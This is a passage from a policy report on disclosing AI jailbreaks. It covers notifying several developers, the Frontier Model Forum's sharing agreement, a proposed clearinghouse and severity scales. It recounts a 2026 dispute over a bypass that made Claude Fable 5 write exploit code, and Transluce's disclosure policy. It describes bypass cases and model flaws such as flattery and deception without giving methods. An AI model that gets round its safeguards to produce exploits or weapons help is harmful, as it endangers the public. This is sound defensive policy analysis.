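Telling more people also makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the method. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with five recipients and 33% with 20, so a reporter has a reason not to select every recipient on a long list. D and E may need the full method to test their own systems, but it can stay out of a public database until the embargo ends.

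Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, offer a way to keep track of such cases. Their model has six events, each of which has either happened or not:

- The vendor learns of the vulnerability.
- A fix is ready.
- Users have the fix.
- The public learns of the vulnerability.
- A working exploit is public.
- Someone observes attacks.

Householder and Spring's model of vulnerability disclosure tracks six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users have the fix, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit is published, and attacks begin. The first three must happen in that order, so the vendor can be at one of four stages. Each of the other three may or may not have happened, which gives eight combinations and 4 × 8 = 32 possible states. In a good outcome, users have the fix before the public learns of the flaw and before attacks begin. To separate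 skilful disclosure from luck, Householder and Spring compare real cases with what would happen if the events came in a random order.

When three developers are affected, each has its own four stages, while the public events are common to all. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 8 = 512 possible states. Because developers can be at different stages, "fixed" is ambiguous in a case that involves several of them. On day 3 in the table above, for example, A has deployed its fix, but B and C are still vulnerable.

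The model fits bypasses badly. It treats a fix as an event that has or hasn't happened, but a new filter might reduce A's failures from 41 in 50 to 2 in 50. A later release could also bring the problem back, and the model has no way to undo an event. Because C has many downloaded copies, "users have the fix" may never become true for it.

The public events are harder to separate because a clear description of a bypass may be enough for a reader to use it, whereas a software company can often describe a vulnerability without releasing working attack code. Attacks are also hard to observe, since A's and B's logs are private and C may have none. A coordinator could still use the model as a checklist by replacing "fix deployed" with each developer's latest measured success rate and the date of the test.

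### Earlier notices to several developers

People have been warning several developers about the same bypass since at least 2023. In July of that year, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* showed that attacks developed on open-weight models could also work on commercial chatbots. Zou and co-authors told several of the companies behind those chatbots before publishing the paper.

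In April 2024 Anthropic described a bypass called many-shot jailbreaking after briefing other developers. Two months later Microsoft published Skeleton Key, another bypass that worked on several companies' models, and said it had shared its findings with other AI providers. In April 2025 CERT/CC issued a public note on two bypasses common to several chat services, which brought such findings into the system it uses for software vulnerabilities.

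In the first three cases, the finders had the contacts to reach other companies, or were large companies themselves. An independent researcher is less likely to have such contacts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even they have needed personal contacts on the right teams to get a finding noticed.

Some companies now do this well without a new institution. Knight reports that the security company LayerX disclosed a way to bypass the safeguards of several AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and that LayerX says the companies responsible have fixed it.

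### The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, first arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about bypasses that Anthropic published. All its members then signed a voluntary sharing agreement, which it announced on March 28, 2025. Its staff had worked with the companies' experts and lawyers for a year to define what the companies could share and to protect them legally.

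According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members can share information of three kinds:

- vulnerabilities, which include bypasses
- threats, such as likely attackers and their methods
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development or cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the six participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or creating training data to close a known gap. Without this restriction, a company would hesitate to share a detailed account of a model's weakness, because the other participants are competitors and could use it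 to make a better product. The lawyers also had to make sure the exchange complied with antitrust law.

In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of bypasses and improved safety protocols, and that it had used the exchange to develop test datasets and guidance on prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses. The Forum says the agreement has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it did not publish how many bypasses were shared, how long repairs took, or any example of a member fixing a bypass because another had reported it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies share their most serious findings promptly or mostly exchange older material.

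In the invented case, A could pass the method to B under the agreement if both were members, but C would not receive it that way unless it was a member too. xAI, the French company Mistral and Chinese developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek do not participate. The Forum planned to pilot sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier companies, and in May 2026 it was still working to expand participation and explore exchanges with governments.

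Even members may not hear of every finding that affects them, because sharing under the agreement is voluntary. Someone who submits a bypass to a bounty programme may have signed an NDA, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether the finder may tell other affected developers. The company that received the report could pass it on through the Forum, but the finder may never learn whether it did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Publishing totals would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

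The Forum argues against attaching legal duties to such exchanges, because companies would share less if sharing a finding automatically triggered a duty to report it to a regulator. As an industry body, the Forum has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the argument is sound for early warnings whose importance nobody yet understands. It is weaker for a confirmed bypass that gives accurate help with a weapon, because a government may need to know about it even if the companies would rather not report it.

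### The proposed clearinghouse

An independent organisation could take over notifying the affected parties. The 2025 proposal that Stanford CRFM announced included a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route standardised reports to them. Myers reported in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that the team was discussing a pilot with partners and planned a prototype website for submitting reports.

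Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse with a broader role. It would accept bypasses all year, check who the submitters are, and grade every finding against a common rubric. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help submitters publish, pay them from a fund the developers provide, and release statistics on how frequent and severe bypasses are and how quickly each model's developer fixed them.

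This would spare the researcher with five developers to contact most of her work. CERT/CC could already do some of this, but it would need outside specialists to judge whether an answer about a pathogen is accurate. A bill introduced in June 2026 by Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer would have NIST develop reporting standards and run a central database of AI flaws, according to Knight. A database would make the flaws easier to study, but someone would still have to contact the developers and manage the embargo.

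#### Cost

Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't estimate what the clearinghouse would cost. Judging by software bounties, sorting reports would probably take up much of the budget. HackerOne received 22% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026). The company expanded its review team, began using AI agents to close spam and duplicates, and now requires submitters to verify their identities.

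Apple capped the number of reports each researcher can submit after receiving a flood of poor AI-written ones. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* describes how Bynario, an Italian start-up, found a way to take full control of a Mac but could not report it because Apple had blocked further submissions. A clearinghouse for bypasses could make the same mistake if it limited submissions to save money, since a report it turned away might contain a universal bypass of safeguards against biological weapons.

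Rewards could also be expensive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four frontier models. OpenAI now offers $50,000 for a universal bypass in biology, so 100 of them would cost $5 million at that rate. The clearinghouse would have to pay for new kinds of weakness rather than every variation, and would then face Google's problem of deciding when two bypasses are the same.

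The cost of a clearinghouse has to be compared with what people spend now, when finders repeat paperwork, several developers investigate the same method separately, and some developers never hear of it. One well-staffed review could cost less overall than five separate ones, but the clearinghouse would pay for it while the savings went to companies and researchers. It is therefore reasonable for developers to contribute, though a clearinghouse that grades its funders needs protection against losing their money over bad grades.

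#### Security

Anyone who broke into a clearinghouse would get working bypasses for many companies' models, including some not yet fixed. Longpre and colleagues recognise this danger, and FLARE-AI reduces it by not storing reports centrally. Reporters can create and download a report without leaving a copy on the server.

This solution won't work for the full clearinghouse, because its staff would need to keep the method long enough to grade it, send it to developers and test their fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearinghouse to host shared datasets for training filters. Storage may be hard to avoid even for FLARE-AI as it grows, because it plans to let recipients retrieve filtered sets of reports and export them in bulk, which presumably requires someone to keep the reports.

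The clearinghouse could store the method separately from the harmful answers, encrypt each developer's material so that only that developer can read it, and delete the answers once experts have graded them. It would need to keep the method, because developers use it to check whether a new model has the same weakness. Refusing to create a clearinghouse wouldn't remove the risk of theft, since bypasses are already in company inboxes and in the collections that Forum members exchange, but it would avoid putting so much of the material in one place.

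#### Whether developers would join

Developers have shown some willingness to cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave advice on FLARE-AI, and six companies agreed to share bypasses through the Forum. Under these arrangements, developers still control what they share and how they respond. The proposed clearinghouse would grade their failures and publish how long each fix took. That would be a much bigger concession, because companies now do their own grading and set their own timetables.

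A clearinghouse could begin with notification alone and show that it handles secrets safely and sends few worthless reports before asking for power over grades or statistics. This would delay the public accountability that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, but developers would have less reason to stay out, and notification alone would still help the users of B's and C's models in the invented case.

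A coordinator doesn't need a developer's consent to send it a warning. CERT/CC can contact a software vendor that has never cooperated with it and publish after 45 days if the vendor does nothing. The threat of publication is much weaker with a dangerous bypass, because publishing the method could harm the people the coordinator is trying to protect. The coordinator could instead publish the developer's name, the date of the warning and the fact that the bypass still works, while keeping the method secret.

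## How the seriousness of a bypass is rated

Developers and governments that learn of a bypass have to decide how urgent it is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the seriousness of a bypass of Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks as a result. Anthropic called the finding minor, while the government treated it as a matter of national security. They had no common scale for rating it. Within five months, Anthropic had proposed a scale and the Frontier Model Forum had released another.

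### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with the company's strongest safeguards to date. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards had to prevent public users from accessing those abilities.

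Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards and described it in a report. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic writes that the government "became aware" of the report, but does not say who passed it on or whether Amazon had told Anthropic first. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, officials heard within days of the launch that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had bypassed the safeguards, and the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

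The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). CNAS notes that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

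| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives the order and suspends both models |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Anthropic objected on the day of the order. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that recalling models over findings like this would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

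Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's evidence with Amazon and the government. It then reported that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, and it named eight of those models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

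Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Lyons (2026), in *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, denied that the Amazon paper described a jailbreak at all. She said she was the only outside expert to have read it. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the bypass as minor at most, but acknowledges very limited knowledge of the specifics.

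The government's reasoning is harder to assess because its letter didn't explain that reasoning. In late June, CNAS described the severity of the bypass as still contested. There is a reasonable case for alarm, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, and a broader failure of the safeguards could have given the public abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. An official who learns of a narrow bypass three days after launch may fear that a broader one will follow. However, Anthropic and outside testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal bypass.

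Anthropic described the finding as a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work, but its own list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes exploit development. Anthropic explains there that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits because attackers can build them from public vulnerability reports. By that standard, the safeguards failed when Fable 5 wrote the exploit code. The failure may still have done little harm, since a much smaller model could write the same code.

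Anthropic fixed the bypass anyway, with a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government's testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Amazon's report is separate from a public claim by a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator to have bypassed Fable 5 shortly after its launch. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this was not a true jailbreak because it didn't get past the separate classifiers that protect high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Anthropic was disputing whether its main safeguards had failed at all, whereas it accepted that the method in Amazon's report worked and disputed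 how much it mattered. Anthropic's account of the government's order mentions only Amazon's report.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The company whose researchers had found the disputed bypass was therefore helping to decide how to rate such findings. Anthropic published an early draft of the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), after Fable 5's return. It covers only cybersecurity.

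Anthropic rates a bypass on four axes. Two concern what an attacker gains from it, and two concern how soon it could cause real harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the method works on | One vulnerability only, which scores 0 | Many different tasks |
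| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret, which scores 0 | The method is public or almost as easy to find |

Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in handling language models. A bypass that takes weeks of careful prompting but then produces attacks that would impress a professional hacker would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain, because the attacker needs expert judgement to tell the good ones from the bad.

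The sum of the four scores determines the level, from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A bypass with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been.

The calculated level is a minimum. Assessors can raise it but can't lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it:

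- A single output is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix the problem soon.
- The bypass becomes much more dangerous in combination with other known weaknesses.

This rule is a sensible precaution, since a developer is more likely to be tempted to play down a finding than to exaggerate it. But it applies only after someone has scored the axes, which also requires judgement. A developer that wanted a low rating could end the calculation by arguing that the capability gain was zero.

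The weaponization axis may also understate the seriousness of some bypasses. Anthropic's earlier outline gave low scores to methods that need skilled prompting and many retries, but a program can do the retrying. The draft's wording is better because it refers to human effort and skill, as long as assessors don't treat a low success rate as human effort.

#### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the widely used Log4j software that became public in December 2021. According to Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?*, Log4Shell received the maximum score of 10.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software flaws.

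In Anthropic's hypothetical cases, someone bypasses a model's safeguards and gets it to find the Log4Shell vulnerability. Two of the cases are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool can find it, so the bypass gets a higher severity rating. The last case is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. The bypass is rated CJS-0, although the model does the same thing in every case.

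The CJS level measures what an attacker gains from a bypass, whereas a CVSS score measures the damage a flaw can do. Log4Shell can still do great damage on an unpatched computer, but an attacker gains nothing from the bypass if a free scanner gives the same result.

The same reasoning would probably put Amazon's finding at CJS-0, if Anthropic's tests were right that other public models could do everything in the report. But the government had responded to the finding by restricting the model. Anthropic announced the scale in the same post that defended its position, so it isn't surprising that the scale supports that position. Comparing a bypass with existing tools is still a fair test, but the result would be more convincing if someone other than Anthropic ran the comparison and published it.

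### The Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0

By November 9, 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had released the first version of its own framework, also for bypasses of cybersecurity safeguards. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four components:

- capability gain, or what new or restricted ability the bypass unlocks
- capability scope, or how broad or powerful that ability is
- ease of deployment, or how easily someone can use the bypass in practice
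- ease of discovery, or how easily others can find and reproduce the method

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that each component gets a score from 0 to 3. The components match Anthropic's four axes closely, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all belong to the Forum, so the framework probably grew out of the CJS draft. The Forum measures capability gain against a baseline that moves as widely available tools improve.

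The Forum warns people not to rely on version 1.0 yet. It is inviting public comments until December 21, 2026, and plans to test the framework on a range of bypasses. Regulators and customers would be unwise to write a minimum score into a rule or contract until it publishes the results.

Both scales leave out biology and chemistry, even though OpenAI and Anthropic reserve their largest rewards for universal bypasses in biology. Extending the scales to these fields wouldn't be easy, because nobody can safely test instructions for a pathogen the way an engineer can run an exploit on a test computer.

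### 0DIN's score

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, has a scale that covers some of those other subjects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each method a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD)

All four terms range from 0 to 1. The table defines them and gives their values in an example that 0DIN published.

| Term | Definition | Published example |
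|---|---|---|
| BV, vendor blast radius | Vendors affected divided by vendors evaluated | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 |
| BM, model blast radius | Models affected divided by models evaluated | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 |
| RT, retargetability | Subjects affected divided by subjects evaluated, or 0 if the method can't be turned to other subjects | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.667 |
| FD, fidelity | Average quality score of the answers, divided by 100 | 80 ÷ 100 = 0.8 |

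The example works out as 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

If the same method worked at only one of the five vendors and on two of the ten models, BV and BM would both fall to 0.2 and the other terms would stay the same. The score would be 10 × (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 5.2, compared with 8.4 if the method worked at every vendor and on every model. The number of systems affected can therefore change the rating a lot, but a method confined to one company can still score more than half of the maximum.

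Scores are comparable only if testers try the same systems. A tester who tried only one company's models and succeeded on all of them would get 1 for both BV and BM under the literal definitions. 0DIN caps the counts at five vendors and 31 models. It also requires a method to work on at least one model other than xAI's Grok, Mistral's models and Cohere's Command R, all of which it considers too prone to breaking content policies.

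Fidelity measures how much prohibited content the model produced. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes seven tests that 0DIN had for this in March 2026. Five covered two illegal drugs, a nerve agent, anthrax, and the misuse of gene editing, and the other two covered copyrighted text. An answer that mentions a relevant substance in passing scores lower than one that explains a procedure. 0DIN uses the framework to sort hundreds of submissions a month and attaches a score to every vulnerability it discloses.

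The formula has no term for how much harm a subject can do. A method that extracted complete nerve-agent instructions from every model, but worked for nothing else, would score 7.0 because its retargetability is zero. The published example scores almost the same, 6.95, and the subjects in such a test could include a Harry Potter novel. The score is useful for ranking methods by how widely they apply, but developers shouldn't use it alone to decide which report to read first.

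### What the scales disagree on

The three scales would often rank the same bypasses differently because they count different things.

| Feature | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 | 0DIN's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Drugs, chemical and biological threats, gene editing, copyright |
| Result | Level from 0 to 4 | Four components, each scored from 0 to 3 | Score from 0 to 10 |
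| Comparison with existing tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Skill needed to use the method | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Ease of finding the method | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Number of vendors affected | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Up to 2.5 of 10 points |

#### The number of vendors

Only 0DIN's score goes up when a method works on more companies' models. "Breadth" in Anthropic's draft refers to the number of tasks, so a method that works on five companies' models but only for one narrow task scores low. This is defensible if each developer uses the scale to plan its own repairs, since its users are at risk whether or not its competitors are affected. But a coordinator choosing between two cases needs to know how many companies each one affects.

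Measuring capability gain against existing tools could even lower the rating of a bypass that transfers. In the earlier invented case, one method worked on models from developers A, B and C. A could argue that attackers gain little from its model because B's and C's models will give them the same help. If B and C argued the same, all three would rate the bypass as harmless.

Anthropic compares a bypass with tools that attackers already have, but does not specify whether those tools include another company's model that also needs a bypass. This question did not arise in the Fable 5 dispute, because Anthropic compared the vulnerabilities in the demonstration with what other models could find without a bypass. The final scale should require comparison with what other models can do without a bypass.

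#### Secrecy

Under Anthropic's draft, a method scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and it gets the full score if the reporter publishes it. 0DIN's score is the same in both cases.

Anthropic's approach makes sense as a measure of present danger, and it matches Schneier's graph for software flaws. But a reporter who respects the embargo lowers the rating of their own finding, so a busy developer may take longer to fix it. A reporter who wanted a faster response would then have a reason to publish.

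The rule also assumes that nobody else has found the method. Rauch thought this was an unsafe assumption to make about software flaws. The draft seems inconsistent here, because it gives the full score to a method that is "so easy to find that it might as well be public", and a trusted reporter may be keeping exactly that kind of method secret.

One solution is to rate each bypass twice, once for the current situation and once for the situation after a leak. The developer would use the second rating to decide how quickly to work during the embargo. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (CVSS) is similarly cautious, with scores based on the worst case for current threats and the user's own circumstances until someone supplies better information.

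### Moving baselines

Developers had trouble choosing a comparison well before the Fable 5 dispute. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice an open question that might benefit from a common approach across the industry. Eight months later, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) pointed out that a cyber capability that is advanced today may become commonplace.

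A severity rating can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. Under Anthropic's draft, a bypass rated CJS-3 in January could be rated CJS-0 in December because another company has released a model that gives the same help to anyone who asks. The rule against lowering a score doesn't prevent this, since a new assessment starts with a new comparison. Every rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

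A moving baseline also lets the least careful developers influence everyone else's ratings. If one company releases a capable model with few safeguards, bypassing better-protected models no longer provides a capability gain. This effect is permanent if the model is open-weight, as Kimi K2.7 is. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost of breaking different models varied more than a hundredfold in one comparison.

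Small increases can also add up without any single one looking serious. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 10% more productive than the previous one did. A bypass of any one model would seem minor when compared with a bypass of the model before it, but after ten releases the attacker would be about 2.6 times as productive as at the start (1.1 to the tenth power).

A moving baseline is useful because it lets a developer judge what fixing the bypass would achieve. Blocking Fable 5 from finding a vulnerability does little to stop an attacker who can find it with Haiku 4.5. A government worried about the overall level of danger also needs a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do with the tools of a particular year. The difference between these baselines may explain some of the disagreement between Anthropic and the government in June. Anthropic was asking what Fable 5 added,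 while officials may have been asking whether the public should have such help from any model.

### Lessons from CVSS

Security teams have used CVSS for about two decades and have often found it frustrating. According to FIRST, the scale has four groups of measures. Base measures describe lasting properties of the flaw, Threat measures describe things that change over time, Environmental measures describe a particular user's circumstances, and Supplemental measures add further information. Most known flaws have Base scores, but the other groups need information that many users never add.

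Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that organisations set repair deadlines by the base score alone, although the score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine. The newsletter cites research that found this approach no better than choosing flaws to fix at random. It also reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has replaced repair rules driven by CVSS with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree to work out how urgently an organisation should act.

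The sum in Anthropic's draft combines lasting and changing properties, which CVSS keeps separate. The number of tasks a method works on is fairly stable, but discoverability can rise suddenly. A powerful but secret bypass could have the same total as a weak one already on a public forum, even though the first needs a quiet, thorough repair and the second needs a quick filter. Developers should therefore publish the four scores as well as the level.

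A scale for bypasses also needs to account for where the model is running. The newsletter Resilient Cyber points out that the same method is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's live computer systems than against a customer-service chatbot. The model's developer often doesn't know what its business customers have connected to the model, so each customer would have to adjust the rating itself. The newsletter doubts that most would, since few adjusted CVSS scores this way.

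The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), another tool from software security, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a known flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, EPSS can give organisations the same protection as CVSS for about an eighth of the repair work. But it would be hard to copy for bypasses, because it draws on data from security companies that observe attacks across the internet, and outsiders can rarely observe the use of a bypass. A similar forecast for bypasses would require developers to pool their records of misuse.

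SSVC is probably the most relevant model for disputes like the one in June, because it links an assessment to a decision. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act, and a severity level doesn't provide one. Even if both sides had rated Amazon's finding CJS-1, they could still have disagreed about whether a CJS-1 bypass justifies suspending a model. Somebody would have to decide in advance which levels require a repair within days, a warning to the government or a temporary shutdown.

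### Who should assign the rating

For now, the company whose safeguards failed usually rates the failure itself. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, it also doesn't guarantee that it will act on a finding. A common scale won't change this if the developer still assigns the ratings.

Self-grading becomes a bigger problem once a rating has consequences. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a bypass belongs to the most severe class, and to notify the government of "significant" bypasses. In both cases, Anthropic itself judges whether the bypass is serious enough to require action. Its example of the most severe class is a bypass that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, but a developer should act urgently well before that point. Anthropic did move quickly on Amazon's finding, which it considered minor, but it was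 under an export ban at the time.

Critics have also objected to developers writing the scale. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own scoring system, and argues that a framework owned by the companies being evaluated will lack credibility. Techzine sees the scale as part of a broader attempt by Anthropic to write rules for the whole industry. In Anthropic's defence, it published the draft early, asked for criticism and involved competitors, and nobody else had produced a scale that could have settled the argument in June.

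Unlike outsiders, developers can also check their logs for signs that anyone has used the method, and they can run it on a version of the model without safeguards to see how much ability it unlocks. Other raters have their own interests. A reporter may earn more money or attention from a high score, and a government may want to justify an order it has already given.

Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards body to run the scale, and considers OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, the most natural choice. OWASP is already developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, which covers bypasses and other problems such as poisoned training data. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the AIVSS project and admits to being biased. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, US government agencies,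 banks and universities, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

Who scores each case probably matters more. The reporter and the developer could each score the four axes and give their reasons, and a third party could decide when their scores differ by more than one level. CAISI could be the third party for cybersecurity, since it already tests Anthropic's safeguards, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. A coordinator such as CERT/CC would have less at stake, though it would need access to the models.

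Before anyone relies on these scales, several people should use them to rate the same set of bypasses without seeing one another's answers. Piao and colleagues checked their coding of vendors' policies in a similar way. If a developer's staff consistently gave lower scores than outside experts, the results would show how large the bias was and which axis it came from. Anthropic's draft includes hypothetical and historical examples with scores, but no test of this kind. The Forum could include one in the trials it has planned for version 1.0.

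## What may be published, and when

A severity rating helps a developer decide how fast to work, but the finder still has to decide whether to publish, how long to wait and how much detail to give. These decisions are separate, so a finder can announce a bypass on the first day and never release the method, or wait two months and then publish almost everything.

### Transluce's policy

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, covers all three decisions in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (version 1.0, August 27, 2026). The policy sorts the flaws Transluce finds into two categories.

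| | Security vulnerabilities | Behavioural flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, likely to give attackers meaningful help soon, and fixable by a specific, feasible measure | Most other problems with a model's behaviour or safeguards |
| Examples | Ordinary security holes, universal bypasses, severe weaknesses in safeguards against cyber or biological misuse | Flattery, manipulation, deception, hate speech, extremism, sexual grooming of minors |
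| Notice to the developer before publication | Generally yes | Case by case |
| Longest wait | Generally 60 days after notice, for publicly available systems | None stated |

A safeguard bypass can be either a security vulnerability or a behavioural flaw. Transluce treats only a "small minority" of safeguard weaknesses as security vulnerabilities, so a method that gets one chatbot to write racist jokes would normally be a behavioural flaw. Before deciding whether to warn the developer about such a flaw, Transluce considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether silence would help or harm the public. If a chatbot flatters people in distress, publishing at once could help them choose a safer product and would be of little use to criminals.

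Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability requires a specific and feasible technical fix, but developers often have no lasting fix for a universal bypass. Read literally, the definition would exclude a bypass of biological weapons safeguards if nobody knew how to fix it, and Transluce would have no general commitment to warn the developer first. Transluce presumably doesn't intend this, since it lists universal bypasses as an example of a security vulnerability. A filter that blocks the reported method could also count as a fix, even if variants still work.

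#### The 60-day limit

The invented malware case shows how the limit would work. The malware method succeeded on systems from developers A, B and C. Suppose Transluce had found it and notified all three on day 0. A deploys its fix on day 2, B on day 21, and C offers protected downloads from day 30. Transluce could wait for all three to act and still publish well before day 60.

If B needed 75 days, Transluce could agree to wait longer, as long as B was making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. B couldn't extend the embargo on its own. This gives a slow developer a reason to show its progress. Transluce doesn't specify what happens if A wants to publish on time and B wants a delay.

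D's and E's systems may also be vulnerable, although the method never worked on them in testing. When Transluce reasonably believes that a vulnerability may transfer, it is permitted but not required to send details to other developers and to companies that host the affected models. This avoids one problem with bounty NDAs, but D and E can't count on a warning.

#### The exceptions

Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It can give developers more detail than it gives the public. The 60-day limit therefore governs when the public learns of a flaw, but Transluce can keep the dangerous details secret for much longer.

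Transluce may also hold back some of its attack prompts, even from the developer, to test the fix later. Suppose it has 100 working prompts, sends the developer 60 and keeps 40. If two of the 60 and 25 of the 40 still work after the fix, the developer has blocked the examples it was sent but left most of the weakness in place. If Transluce had sent all 100, it would have needed to write new prompts to discover this.

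Another exception lets Transluce publish without first warning a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This protects testers and gives companies a reason to improve their terms. It could apply to many companies, since few have terms that clearly protect people who study bypasses. However, the public may be most at risk from publication without notice, and they had no say in the developer's terms. The exception is easier to defend if Transluce withholds the bypass method.

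Binding agreements can also override the policy. Transluce sometimes tests systems with privileged access, and the contract may include an NDA. In those cases, it promises to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the contract allows. Readers of its reports therefore need to know the terms of access before assuming that the 60-day limit applied. Transluce may also remove sensitive personal information it finds while testing.

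### What AEF-1 requires, and how SecureBio differs

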